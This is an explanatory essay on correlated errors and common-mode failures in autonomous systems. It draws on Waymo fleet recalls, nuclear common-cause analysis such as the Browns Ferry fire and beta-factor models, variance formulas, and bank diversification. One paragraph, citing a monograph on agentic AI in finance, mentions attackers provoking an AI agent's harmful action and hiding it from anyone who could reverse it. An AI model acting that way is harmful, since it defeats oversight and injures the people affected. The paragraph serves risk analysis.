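# Correlated Errors and Common-Mode Failures in Autonomous Systems, Compared with Average Error Rates

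## What are correlated errors and common-mode failures?

Correlated errors are errors that occur together more often than they would if each system erred independently. One form is the common-mode failure, in which a single cause makes several machines, or several parts of one machine, fail in the same way. Nuclear engineers have long studied these failures because one cause can disable both a machine and its backup. The same concern now applies to autonomous systems, since one company can run the same driving software in thousands of cars, and many organisations can build products on the same AI model.

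Suppose a thousand human drivers each cross all thousand junctions in a town once, and each misjudges a different junction. They make a thousand mistakes in a million crossings, one at each junction. If a thousand cars running copies of one program made the same crossings, and the program misjudged one junction, they would also make a thousand mistakes, but all at that junction.

The average error rate, which is errors divided by opportunities to err (crashes per million miles, for instance), is the same in both cases. Public debate about driverless cars relies largely on this kind of number. Schneier's December 2025 post *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes both a neurosurgeon who wants driverless cars adopted quickly, given more than 39,000 US road deaths in a year, and an author who finds it disturbing that road trials continue after people have died in them. Both count deaths and injuries, but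 in the passages Schneier quotes, neither asks whether the errors behind those deaths happen separately or together.

A fleet can have a low average crash rate even if every vehicle has the same fault, because the average measures how often crashes happen, not whether the vehicles share a fault. The robotaxi company Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company has also issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled to them by hand. Waymo owns its fleet, so a recall usually means new software or a limit on where the cars may go.

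### Independence and redundancy

Two systems err independently when an error by one doesn't change the odds of an error by the other. Pairwise correlation, written ρ, measures the departure from independence. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. For AI models, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, define it as how strongly the sizes of two models' errors go together when both get the same new input. The drivers in the imaginary town have a correlation slightly below zero, since no two of them ever make a mistake at the same junction. Real drivers, like a fleet, have a correlation above zero, because fog or a badly signed exit causes many of them to make mistakes. Any comparison with a fleet has to allow for that.

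Correlation does not change the expected number of errors. It changes how much they cluster, as measured by the variance, and whether the clustering matters depends on what the errors do when they occur together. A thousand scraped bumpers at one junction over a year cost about as much as a thousand scraped bumpers across town, and they are easier to fix because there is only one place to investigate. But a thousand cars stuck on the approach to one hospital in the same hour could keep ambulances from getting through, which is much less likely if the same number of cars get stuck at different times and places.

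Correlated failures are most clearly harmful when one system is meant to back up another. Redundancy means having more components than the task needs, so that the whole still works if one fails. Suppose a safety device fails once in a thousand demands. Two such devices that fail independently will fail together once in a million demands. If every failure comes from a flaw that both devices share, they will fail together once in a thousand, and the second device adds no protection. Most real equipment falls between these two cases, and engineers describe where using the beta factor, which is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its partners.

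Redundancy usually comes from duplicating the same equipment, so the copies can share a flaw. *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), an International Atomic Energy Agency report on the instruments and controls of nuclear plants, notes that the parallel channels of a redundant system mostly have identical designs and run the same software, so redundancy alone may not be enough. This was less of a worry with older analogue equipment, because engineers assumed that a shared cause of failure would be slow, such as corrosion or wear. Software does not wear out, but a flaw in it can lie dormant in every channel until an untested condition triggers it.

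A coupling factor is something the failing items share that allows one cause to affect them all. It may be software, a design, a supplier, a location, a data source, or a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on each unit.

### Common cause and common mode

Many texts use "common-cause failure" and "common-mode failure" interchangeably. A common-cause failure is the failure of several items from one cause. *Common cause failures* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of electrical engineering, adds that the items would otherwise be considered independent. *Common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the nuclear part of the same vocabulary, requires that the items fail from one cause and in the same way. If a fire in an equipment room burns through one sensor's cable and leaves a second sensor reading too high, the failure is common-cause only. If the heat makes both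 sensors read twenty degrees too high, the failure is also common-mode.

An engineer can set an alarm to sound when two sensors disagree, which catches faults that affect them differently. If both sensors fail in the same way, their readings still match and the comparison doesn't detect the fault. Voting has the same weakness, because a system that follows any two matching channels out of three will follow the wrong ones if two share the same error.

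The terminology has never been fully standardised. Electropedia's entry *common mode failures* (2024) requires only that the failures share a mode, not a cause, so two cars with flat tyres would qualify even if one hit a nail and the other had a bad valve. The IAEA avoids "common-mode" because it considers "common cause" broader. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, found no standard definition of "common-cause failure" either.

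IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's glossary, reproduces probably the best account of the confusion between "common cause" and "common mode", which comes from a standard for storage tanks. Parts that fail from a shared cause normally fail in the same way, so people use "common mode" even though it is imprecise. The overlap is even closer in software, because identical programs give identical responses to identical inputs, and when one cause makes several copies fail, they usually fail in the same way. The nuclear sense of the term (one cause, one manner of failing) therefore fits a fleet of identical cars.

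### Three levels at which systems share errors

At the smallest level, correlated errors occur inside a single machine. For example, if four channels of a reactor's protection system calculate a pressure with the same faulty library routine, all four get the same wrong value, and their unanimous vote doesn't reveal the error.

At the next level, the same failure affects several copies of one machine in a fleet. In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the software had wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. Two human drivers might have made the same misjudgement, but a repeat was far more likely because both cars used the same prediction software.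 Similarly, in nuclear engineering, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2022) has studied common-cause events that affected several reactor units at one site, which are less familiar than those that affect several parts in one unit.

Systems from different makers can also have correlated errors, even when no developer has deliberately copied another. The developers may have trained on the same public data, used similar algorithms or started from the same foundation model, a large general model that others adapt to their own tasks. Li and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which several hospitals each develop a model to set drug doses, all from similar public datasets, and the models prescribe wrong doses at the same time. In their experiments, they trained several types of model on one set of California house prices and found that the errors of every pair were positively correlated, most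 strongly where the algorithms were alike. Predicting house prices is very different from driving, and the result shows only that separate models can share errors without sharing code.

The level at which errors are correlated affects who can notice the correlation. A designer can inspect the channels of one machine, and an operator can search its own fleet's records, but often no single party holds the records from all makers. The level also affects the remedy. A customer who distrusts one fleet can switch to a rival, but this helps only if the rival's system fails on different cases. Researchers use the term "monoculture" when many users rely on the same system or nearly identical ones.

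When enough parts fail together to stop the larger system from working, the failure is systemic, a term familiar from banking. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, define systemic risk as the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to individual parts of it. They treat correlation among the parts as the evidence for it. They found writers using the phrase with at least three meanings. The first is a big shock that hits nearly everybody. The second is a chain of defaults, in which one bank's default ruins its creditors and then theirs. In the third, trouble at one bank leads depositors and lenders to scrutinize other banks with similar exposures and withdraw their money. Kaufman and Scott found little sign in the US record that chains of defaults bring down sound banks. Trouble did spread, but almost exclusively to banks with the same or similar exposures.

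Copies of one program have nearly identical exposures. The banking case also suggests that the reaction to a few failures can stop units that have not failed, which a purely technical account would miss. Waymo reported eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November 2026, with no collisions or injuries. California officials then barred its cars from all of the state's freeways, and the company soon withdrew freeway trips nationwide, as Rivers reported. Very few of the cars that lost access can have entered a closed lane, but they ran the same software, which was a sensible reason for a regulator to stop them.

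### Shared defects and simultaneous failures

The IAEA distinguishes a fault, which may go unnoticed in a system for years, from its trigger, the event or condition that turns the fault into a failure. Several systems fail together only if they contain the same fault and meet the same trigger at about the same time. Even a fault shared by every copy may never meet its trigger, and some failures do no harm because nobody needs the function at that moment.

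This leads to two situations that discussions of driverless cars easily confuse. A shared defect is present in every copy, but its trigger occurs sporadically, so the failures are scattered. In a simultaneous failure, the trigger reaches every copy at once.

Waymo's recalls are of the former kind. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter from the US road-safety regulator, covers 3,791 units, but the defect is dangerous only when a car comes to a flooded road. A later form, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), concerns cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo reported that all 3,871 affected vehicles had the defect. It listed thirteen events over about five weeks: one on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, then seven on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area. Even the seven events on 18 May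 involved fewer than one in five hundred of the affected cars. The events do cluster by date, as one would expect when several cars with the same software meet similar roadworks on the same day. A shared defect can therefore produce small clusters of failures well short of a fleet-wide failure.

A trigger that reaches every system at once can be as simple as a date. The IAEA's examples include 29 February and the switch to or from daylight saving time, which affect every clock in a region together. Maintenance staff can also disable all channels by applying the same wrong setting to each, so the agency suggests procedures that forbid changing parameters in more than one channel at a time. In a car fleet, the trigger could be a faulty software update or the loss of a network that every vehicle needs. The robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan are the closest that road traffic has come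 to this kind of failure.

The IAEA counts failures as concurrent if the interval between them is too short for repair or recovery. By that test the two Phoenix collisions were concurrent, since Waymo began to send out corrected software nine days later. The test suits a reactor, where the second channel has to keep working until the first is fixed. It is too strict for cars, because neither Waymo vehicle was a backup for the other and the first collision didn't make the second worse. A better test for a fleet is whether the police, tow crews, and remote assistance staff, who respond to a driverless car's requests for help over a network, can deal with one car before the next one needs them. If they can, the failures remain separate incidents. If hundreds of cars need them in the same quarter of an hour, each stopped car makes the others harder to clear.

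The average error rate counts each crash from a shared defect when it happens, so a fleet's record already includes that harm or soon will. A simultaneous failure that has not yet occurred adds nothing to the record, however bad it would be. Even ordinary crash rates take a lot of driving to establish. The 2016 study *Driving to safety*, whose abstract Schneier quotes, estimated that demonstrating reliability on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. If a fleet does crash less often than the people it replaces, how likely and how large would a simultaneous failure have to be to cancel that gain, and which autonomous systems could plausibly suffer one?

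## How can a lower error rate come with a higher risk of disaster?

An operator can use the average error rate to work out how many failures to expect in a year, but not how many will happen on the worst day. Two imaginary fleets of 1,000 vehicles show the difference. In fleet A, each vehicle fails independently with probability 0.002 each day. Fleet B runs better software with one dangerous flaw. Each day there is a 0.0005 chance that a trigger reaches all 1,000 vehicles and they fail together. On all other days, each vehicle fails independently with probability 0.0005.

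Fleet A averages two failures a day, and Fleet B averages one. Half of B's average comes from scattered faults (1,000 vehicles × 0.0005) and half from the shared flaw (a 0.0005 daily chance of 1,000 failures). Over 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, the expected totals are 4,000 failures in A and 2,000 in B, but about 1,000 of B's would come on a single day. B has a day with 100 or more failures about once every five and a half years. The chance of that many failures in A on any given day is less than one in 10^100.

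B will also usually look safer than it is. A year has an 83% chance of passing without the shared failure, and in such a year B averages only half a failure a day. Anyone comparing one-year records would then conclude that B fails a quarter as often as A, when it actually fails half as often.

### Why correlation increases the variance

The usual measure of how much a count varies from day to day is its variance, or the square root of the variance, the standard deviation. Suppose each of n systems fails with probability p, and scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of one score is p(1−p), which is close to p when failures are rare. If the systems fail independently, the variance of the total number of failures is the sum of these variances, n·p(1−p).

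If they are correlated, each pair adds something as well. For two systems with pairwise correlation ρ, the covariance (how much their scores move together) is ρ·p(1−p). There are n(n−1) such terms, because the square of a sum contains every pair twice. Adding them to the n separate variances gives

Variance of the number of failures = n·p(1−p)·[1 + (n−1)ρ]

*Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* (Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, 2008) uses this formula for groups of identical items, such as similar loans. The part before the bracket is the variance if failures were independent. Correlation multiplies that variance by the factor in the bracket, which contains n−1 because each system has n−1 others to fail with.

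In fleet A, ρ is zero, so the variance is 1,000 × 0.002 × 0.998, or about 2, and the standard deviation is 1.4. In fleet B, p is just under 0.001. When one of B's vehicles fails, the chance that the shared flaw caused it is about one half, and the shared flaw makes every other vehicle fail too, so ρ is about 0.5. The bracket and the variance are then both about 500, and the standard deviation is about 22. B's mean is half of A's, but its standard deviation is about sixteen times as large.

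Because n−1 multiplies ρ, a correlation too small to notice between two cars can greatly increase the variance in a large fleet. With 1,000 vehicles, a ρ of 0.001 doubles the variance, and 0.01 multiplies it by eleven. Yet at a ρ of 0.01, learning that one car has failed raises the chance that any other given car has failed by only about one percentage point.

Correlation can also be negative, but not by much in a large group. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) gives the lower limit for a group of n as −1/(n−1) when the expected number of failures is a whole number. At that limit, the number of failures has zero variance, so it is the same every time. The thousand drivers of the imaginary town, who together made exactly one mistake at each junction, are at this limit.

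Vehicles' failures can be correlated even when no vehicle affects another. In a paper on borrowers who default, *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation*, Palaisti (2026) writes the variance of the number of failures as n·p(1−p) + n(n−1)·Var(Q), where n is the number of borrowers, or here vehicles, and p is the average probability of failure. Q is the probability of failure under the current shared conditions, and Var(Q) measures how much Q varies. On a clear day Q might be 0.0005 for every car and in thick fog 0.003. In any given weather the cars fail independently, but across many days their failures cluster because fog raises Q for all of them at once. Statisticians call the extra variation overdispersion.

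### Why a larger fleet doesn't average the risk away

An operator may care more about the share of its vehicles that fail than about the number. Independent failures become more predictable in this respect as a fleet grows, for the same reason that a large insurer can forecast its claims better than a small one. Correlated failures do so only up to a point. If σ² stands for p(1−p), the variance of a single score, dividing the earlier formula by n² gives

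Variance of the share that fails = (1−ρ)σ²/n + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the second doesn't contain n, so the variance can never fall below ρσ². *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to AI agents trading in a simulated market and calls ρσ² the floor.

In fleet A, the share of vehicles failing in a day has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points with a thousand vehicles and less than 0.005 points with a million. In fleet B, it is 2.2 points at either size. With 100,000 vehicles, A would have about 200 failures a day, give or take 14, so 300 tow trucks would be enough on practically every day. B would need only about 50 trucks on an ordinary day, but 100,000 on the bad day when the whole fleet fails.

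The floor also limits what an operator can learn from having many copies. For estimating B's failure rate, one day of results from all 1,000 vehicles is about as informative as one day from two independent vehicles. Adding more cars on the same day would hardly improve the estimate, but adding more days would, because each day is another chance for the trigger to occur.

### Why ρ alone doesn't give the size of the worst day

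We can calculate the variance from p and ρ alone, but those two numbers don't fully describe the risk, because ρ describes only pairs of cars. We can know how often two cars fail together without knowing how often the other 998 fail with them.

Fleet C has the same mean and the same ρ as fleet B, but its failures follow a beta-binomial model, a standard way of describing clustered counts. Each day, the model draws a failure probability Q from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. The vehicles then fail independently with that probability. The distribution's two parameters, α and β, determine the mean, p = α/(α+β), and, as Hisakado and colleagues show, the correlation, ρ = 1/(α+β+1). (This β is unrelated to the beta factor of redundant equipment.) Matching fleet B requires an α of about 0.001 and a β just under 1. Q is then almost zero on nearly every day, but occasionally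 it is 3%, 40% or 90%. C could represent a fleet whose shared faults vary in reach, with some affecting a district and others most of the country.

| | Fleet A (independent) | Fleet B (all-or-nothing flaw) | Fleet C (beta-binomial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failures per day | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise correlation ρ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 22 | 22 |
| Days with no failures | 14% | 61% | 99% |
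| More than 20 failures in a day | effectively never | every 5.5 years | every 8.5 months |
| 100 or more | effectively never | every 5.5 years | every 14 months |
| 500 or more | effectively never | every 5.5 years | every 4 years |
| All 1,000 | effectively never | every 5.5 years | every 2,700 years |

B and C have the same average error rate, correlation and standard deviation, but very different risks of disaster. C would overwhelm a city that can cope with 20 stopped cars a day about eight times as often as B would. However, a company that could survive anything short of losing its whole fleet at once should strongly prefer C.

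Hisakado and colleagues study B's pattern under the name "Binomial plus", an ordinary binomial distribution with a small added peak at the point where everything fails. They plot it beside a beta-binomial with the same p and ρ for a group of 30. The beta-binomial's bad outcomes are spread over a wide range, while those of Binomial plus are concentrated at 30 failures.

Fontana and colleagues calculated how much the number of defaults in a bad outcome can vary when p and ρ are fixed. They took 100 borrowers, each with a 1.7% chance of default, and looked for the 99% quantile, which is the number of defaults a lender would stay within 99% of the time. With only the 1.7% known, the quantile could be anywhere from 1 to 100. Adding a ρ of 0.5 narrowed the range only to between 1 and 93. A beta-binomial model with the same values gives a single figure, 57, but that precision comes from the choice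 of model.

Their tables also show that, in the beta-binomial model, raising ρ from one sixth to one half and then to five sixths increases the 99% quantile from 29 defaults to 57 and then 94, but lowers the 95% quantile from 11 to 5 and then 0. With the mean fixed, stronger correlation concentrates the same average number of failures in fewer periods, so moderately bad periods become rarer while the worst ones get worse. An operator who tracks only moderately bad days could therefore see improvement while the risk of a disaster grows.

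*Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022), another study of loans, concludes that p and ρ matter most for the number of defaults outside the extreme percentiles. That may be enough for a lender planning for an ordinary year. The finding is less useful for rare failures in a large fleet, where B and C differ even on ordinary days (61% of days pass without a failure for B and 99% for C), and it does not apply to disasters, which are the extreme percentiles.

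### When clustered failures do more harm

The comparison so far covers only the number of failures, but people care about harm. If every failure does the same harm whatever else happens that day, total harm is proportional to the number of failures, and B does half as much harm as A, no matter how many of its failures fall on the same day.

Now suppose that police and tow crews in the fleet's city can clear 20 stopped cars a day, and that only the cars beyond those 20 do real harm. Fleet A would exceed that limit about once in 500 billion years. Fleet B exceeds it every five and a half years, by 980 cars, so it is clearly worse despite its lower error rate.

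Most cases lie between these two, because ordinary failures do some harm and failures on an overloaded day do more. Call the harm of an ordinary failure 1, and let k be the average harm of a failure on the day when all of B's vehicles fail. A's expected harm is 2 a day. B's is 0.5 from scattered failures plus 0.5k from the shared flaw, so B is worse when k is greater than 3. If the shared failure were half as likely, k would have to be greater than 6. Exceeding a capacity therefore makes B worse only if the overload multiplies the harm of each failure enough. A multiple above three seems plausible for cars that block ambulances, but not for scraped bumpers. For real robotaxis, the same comparison needs crash data and some estimate of how often a whole fleet fails.

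The risk also depends on who has to deal with the failures. If fleet B's vehicles were divided among 50 cities, with 20 in each, no city's crews would face more than 20 failures at once, and the shared flaw would overload none of them. But a single remote assistance centre serving all 50 cities would still receive 1,000 requests at once. The capacity of a crew, road or call centre should therefore be compared with the number of failures that affect it at once, which can be much smaller than the number across the fleet.

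Clustering sometimes reduces harm. Suppose the vehicles all use one tunnel, and the first failure each day closes it for the rest of the day, so later failures do no further harm. Fleet A would close the tunnel on 86% of days, fleet B on 39%, and fleet C on less than 1%. B does better than A partly because its error rate is lower and partly because its failures cluster. An independent fleet with the same average as B, one failure a day, would close the tunnel on 63% of days.

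Harm is convex when each additional failure does more damage than the one before, and concave when it does less. If the average number of failures stays the same, clustering caused by shared conditions raises expected harm when harm is convex, lowers it when harm is concave, and does not change it when harm is proportional to the number of failures.

*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) analyses an example with convex losses, in which farms take fertiliser advice from machine learning models. Each farm bears the loss from its own wrong dose. Everyone also bears a collective loss that grows with the square of the farms' average error, because over-fertilising a whole region does more damage than errors that cancel out between neighbours. A weight, λ, sets how much this collective loss counts relative to the private ones.

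When λ is zero, every farm should use the most accurate model. Above a certain λ, some farms should use the second most accurate instead. For a large number of farms, this threshold is (r₂−r₁)/(2ρr₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the two models' expected squared errors and ρ is the fraction of a model's error that all its users share. If the second model's expected squared error is 20% higher and a quarter of the error is shared, the threshold is 0.4.

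Belgaid calculated thresholds between 0.35 and 2.34 for five kinds of cereal farming in Morocco, assuming that a quarter of the error is shared. Because that share and any value of λ are assumptions, the results don't show that real farms have passed the threshold. The formula also assumes that the two models' shared errors are independent of each other. If they are strongly correlated, moving farms to the second model reduces accuracy with almost no benefit.

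### Banks that become safer and more alike

Banks face a familiar tension between individual and collective safety. In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011), Beale, Rand and colleagues start from the standard advice that a bank should spread its money over many assets. Doing so lowers that bank's probability of failure. But if many banks spread their money in similar ways, they end up holding much the same assets, and the probability that several fail together can rise.

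Two banks can each become less likely to fail while becoming more likely to fail together. Suppose there are two assets, and in any year each has a 10% chance of losing 40% of its value and a 1% chance of losing all of it, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than 30% of what it holds. If each bank puts everything into a different asset, each has an 11% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1.2%. If both banks split their money equally between the two assets, they can survive a 40% loss on one asset, and fail only if at least one asset is wiped out or both lose 40%. Each bank's chance of failing falls to 3%, but because the banks hold the same portfolio, they always fail together, so the chance of a joint failure rises from 1.2% to 3%.

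The better arrangement again depends on how harm grows as more banks fail together. Splitting the money cuts the expected number of failures from 0.22 a year to 0.06. It remains the better choice unless two banks failing together do more than eleven times the damage of one failing alone. Beale and colleagues argue that economic disruption tends to grow disproportionately as more banks fail at once. In their models, the amount of risk banks carry and the differences between their holdings explain most of the expected cost of multiple failures. They suggest that regulators could encourage banks to diversify differently from one another, so that each keeps much of its own safety without copying the rest.

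The 1% chance of a total loss causes the problem in the example. Splitting the money protects both banks from moderate losses but exposes both to every severe one. In later work on such networks, Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013), in *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, found that diversification becomes harmful when only about 2% of shocks come from a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme events are far more common than under a bell curve. Software buyers face a similar problem. Each buyer who picks the product with the lowest error rate makes a sensible choice, but they may all end up with the same product.

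### Should only expected harm count?

A serious objection is that only expected harm should matter. Suppose every failure injures one person, equally badly. Over 2,000 days, fleet A injures about 4,000 people and fleet B about 2,000. Choosing A because B's worst day is so terrible means accepting about 2,000 more injuries to avoid having many on a single day. That is hard to justify to the people who get hurt. Disasters attract more attention than scattered accidents, and a regulator who is guided by that attention may well cause more suffering overall.

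I think this objection succeeds on its own terms, and the reply from capacity limits doesn't really dispute it.

The average error rate measures expected harm when each failure does the same harm. Capacity limits are a reason to doubt that each failure does, because a person hurt on a day when ambulances can't get through is likely to suffer more harm. In that case, expected harm is still the right thing to compare, but the average error rate no longer measures it.

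Multiplying averages can hide the same problem. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a monograph on AI agents that act without waiting for a person, estimates harm by multiplying the chance of a harmful action, its severity, and the number of accounts or systems it can reach. An attacker can raise all three at once by provoking the action, hiding it from anyone who could reverse it, and gaining wider access. In the monograph's worked example, the true expected harm is 2.1 times the product of the three averages. The inputs are illustrative, but multiplying averages would underestimate the harm wherever the three factors rise together.

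Another reply is that some harm is irreversible. A bank can hold capital against a loss of money, but *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* points out that no reserve can recover leaked data or undo some destructive actions, and concludes that such harm calls for prevention. This is a good argument against relying on compensation, but by itself it doesn't favour fleet A over fleet B. Deaths on separate days are just as irreversible as deaths on the same day, and A has more deaths. Irreversibility counts against correlation only when recovery depends on some of the systems surviving. If a hospital keeps copies of its records on five servers, staff can restore any one server from the others, but losing all five together destroys the records for good.

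Risk aversion, the willingness to pay something to avoid a large loss, is a reason to use a criterion other than expected harm. It makes most sense for someone the loss could ruin. If an insurer pays $10,000 for each failure, fleet A costs it $20,000 a day on average and fleet B costs it $10,000, but B could require it to pay $10 million in a single day. The insurer could pool B's risk with that of other fleets, which works if their bad days are independent but fails if they all run the same software.

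*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports a similar worry from Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon. Insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer, but they cannot easily price a failure at an AI provider that hits many customers together. Hurricanes also cause many claims at once, but insurers can see the cause and estimate the damage from the wind speed, and they have no comparable measure for a faulty model update.

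Unlike an insurer, a national government can absorb the loss of a thousand cars in a day, so it has little reason to spend more than the expected harm to prevent that loss. It has more reason to be cautious as the possible failure grows to include hospitals, payments or electricity, because one bad day could then damage the services that recovery depends on.

These comparisons all depend heavily on the probability of a joint failure. For fleet B it was assumed to be 0.0005 a day, but engineers who build reactors and aircraft have to estimate it from equipment that rarely fails.

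## How do engineers analyse failures that defeat redundancy?

Engineers estimate the probability of a joint failure by dividing each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those whose cause also affects the components redundant with it. Most operators have too few joint failures to make an estimate from their own records, so engineers combine pooled records from many sites with a search for what the components have in common. This work, known as common-cause analysis, grew out of attempts in the 1970s to calculate the probability of a serious nuclear accident.

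A nuclear reactor has several ways to cool its core, and multiplying their failure probabilities together gave implausibly small results. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US government published in 1975, made a rough correction by taking the geometric mean of two joint probabilities, one calculated as if the components were independent and the other as if they shared every failure. For two devices that each fail once in a thousand demands, the result is about one in 32,000. But the formula gives the same figure whether the devices stand side by side or in separate buildings.

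*Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (Fleming, 1974) introduced the beta factor, a fraction that engineers could estimate from failure records and adjust to a particular design. They still use it widely.

### The Browns Ferry fire

Fleming's report appeared the year before a fire made shared failures a practical concern for every US nuclear plant. On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to check for air leaks. The candle ignited a temporary polyurethane seal where cables passed through a wall, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014).

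Thousands of cables burned for about seven and a half hours. The NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) recounts that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and many of Unit 2's. An NRC bulletin from the following month describes how the operators improvised. They shut Unit 1 down by hand, lowered its pressure through relief valves, and supplied water with a condensate booster pump and the pumps that serve the control rods.

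The coupling factor was location. The cooling systems backed one another up, but their cables ran through the same space, which testing the pumps would not have revealed. The failure was common-cause but not strictly common-mode, because the damaged cables stopped some equipment from working and made other equipment start without a command.

Engineers knew before the Browns Ferry fire that backups should be physically separate. The NRC's predecessor had issued guidance on the independence of electrical systems in February 1974, but the plant's construction permit dated from 1966. In *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) point out that much of what seemed obvious after the fire had not been obvious before it. After the fire, US plants had to keep redundant safety cables at least 20 feet apart or protect them with fire barriers, according to the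 trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The magazine puts the direct loss at $10 million and the indirect loss, much of it for replacement electricity, at $300–500 million in 1976 dollars.

### Root cause, coupling factor and defence

The standard procedure comes from two guides written for the NRC. The consultancy Pickard, Lowe and Garrick prepared the first, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (NUREG/CR-4780, 1988), for the commission and the power industry's research institute. The second, NUREG/CR-5485, followed in 1998.

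Engineers begin with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would stop the system. They then look for groups of components that one cause could plausibly disable together. According to NRC staff's summary of the second guide, the components in such a group are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A plant has too many groups to study each one closely, so analysts first give every group a pessimistic value and keep only the groups that noticeably affect the result.

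For each remaining group, the analysts identify what could make one component fail, what could expose the others to the same cause, and what defences could prevent this. Suppose a technician follows a faulty written procedure while servicing a plant's two emergency diesel generators on the same afternoon, and leaves the fuel valve closed on both. The root cause is the mistake in the procedure. The coupling factors are the shared procedure, technician and date.

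The plant could correct the procedure, which removes the root cause. It could also have a different crew service the second generator a week later, and test each generator after its service. If the test reveals the closed valve on the first generator, the second crew can avoid the mistake. Even without a test, different crews are less likely to make the same mistake. Each generator might then fail as often as before, but the two would fail together less often. A defence against coupling can therefore make a plant much safer without changing any component's average error rate.

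Analysts next estimate how often failures are shared, put those figures into the fault tree, and see which combinations contribute most to the risk. Under NRC guidance, they use similar reasoning when inspectors find a deficiency in one component. If the same deficiency could have affected the other components in its group, analysts raise the probability of a common-cause failure for the whole group. According to the guidance, this increase often accounts for a substantial part of the deficiency's importance.

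### Working with the beta factor

Let Q be the probability that one channel fails when needed. The beta-factor model splits Q into a shared part, βQ, and a part that belongs to that channel alone, (1−β)Q. Two channels fail together if a shared cause strikes or if their separate failures happen to coincide:

Probability of joint failure ≈ βQ + [(1−β)Q]²

If each of two channels fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and a tenth of those failures are shared (β = 0.1), shared failures disable both channels on 1 demand in 10,000. Independent failures that happen to coincide add less than 1 in a million. Joint failure is therefore about a hundred times as likely as it would be if the channels failed independently.

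Now suppose the plant replaces both channels with better ones that fail half as often, but β rises to 0.3.

| Per million demands | Failures of each channel | β | Joint failures from coincidence | Joint failures from a shared cause | All joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent channels | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Original channels | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 100 | about 101 |
| Replacement channels | 500 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 150 | about 150 |

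Each replacement channel is twice as reliable as the original, but the two are about 50% more likely to fail together. This could happen if the plant replaced two ageing analogue controllers, which drift out of adjustment at different times, with two digital controllers that run the same program. Per million demands, the change would remove 550 separate failures from each channel and add 50 failures shared by both.

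β can rise without joint failures becoming more common. If the new controllers had removed 500 separate failures and none of the 100 shared ones, β would have doubled to 0.2, but joint failures would have stayed at about 100 per million. The most important figure for a redundant pair is the rate of shared failures, βQ, which a buyer can't calculate if the supplier quotes only Q or only β.

Adding a third identical channel to the original pair barely helps. If the channels failed independently, all three would fail together once in a billion demands, but the beta-factor model still gives about 1 in 10,000 because it assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. For two channels that rarely fail, β nearly equals the pairwise correlation ρ.

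### Groups of three or more

In the beta-factor model, a component fails either alone or with its whole group, like the vehicles of fleet B. This covers every possible failure in a pair, but in a group of four pumps, a shared cause might easily disable only two, which the model leaves out. An NRC report on estimating shared failures found that the model is conservative and sometimes overestimates the true probability by several orders of magnitude.

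Fleming and a colleague extended the model in 1983 into the multiple-Greek-letter model, which uses more parameters for larger groups of components. In this model, β is the probability that a component's failure is shared with at least one partner, γ is the probability that a shared failure reaches at least two partners, and δ is the probability that a failure that reaches two partners also reaches a third.

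The alpha-factor model, which Mosleh and Siu introduced in 1987, counts failure events rather than failed components. For a group of three components, α₁ is the fraction of events in which one fails, α₂ the fraction in which two fail, and α₃ the fraction in which all three fail. These fractions are easier to estimate properly because the records consist of events. Counting components would treat one accident that disabled three pumps as three pieces of evidence.

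Suppose the records for groups of three pumps contain 100 failure events, of which 95 involved one pump, 3 involved two and 2 involved all three. The alpha factors are then 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The events include 107 pump failures (95 + 6 + 6), of which 12 were shared, so β is 12/107, or about 0.11. Half of those 12 belonged to events that disabled all three pumps, so γ is 0.5.

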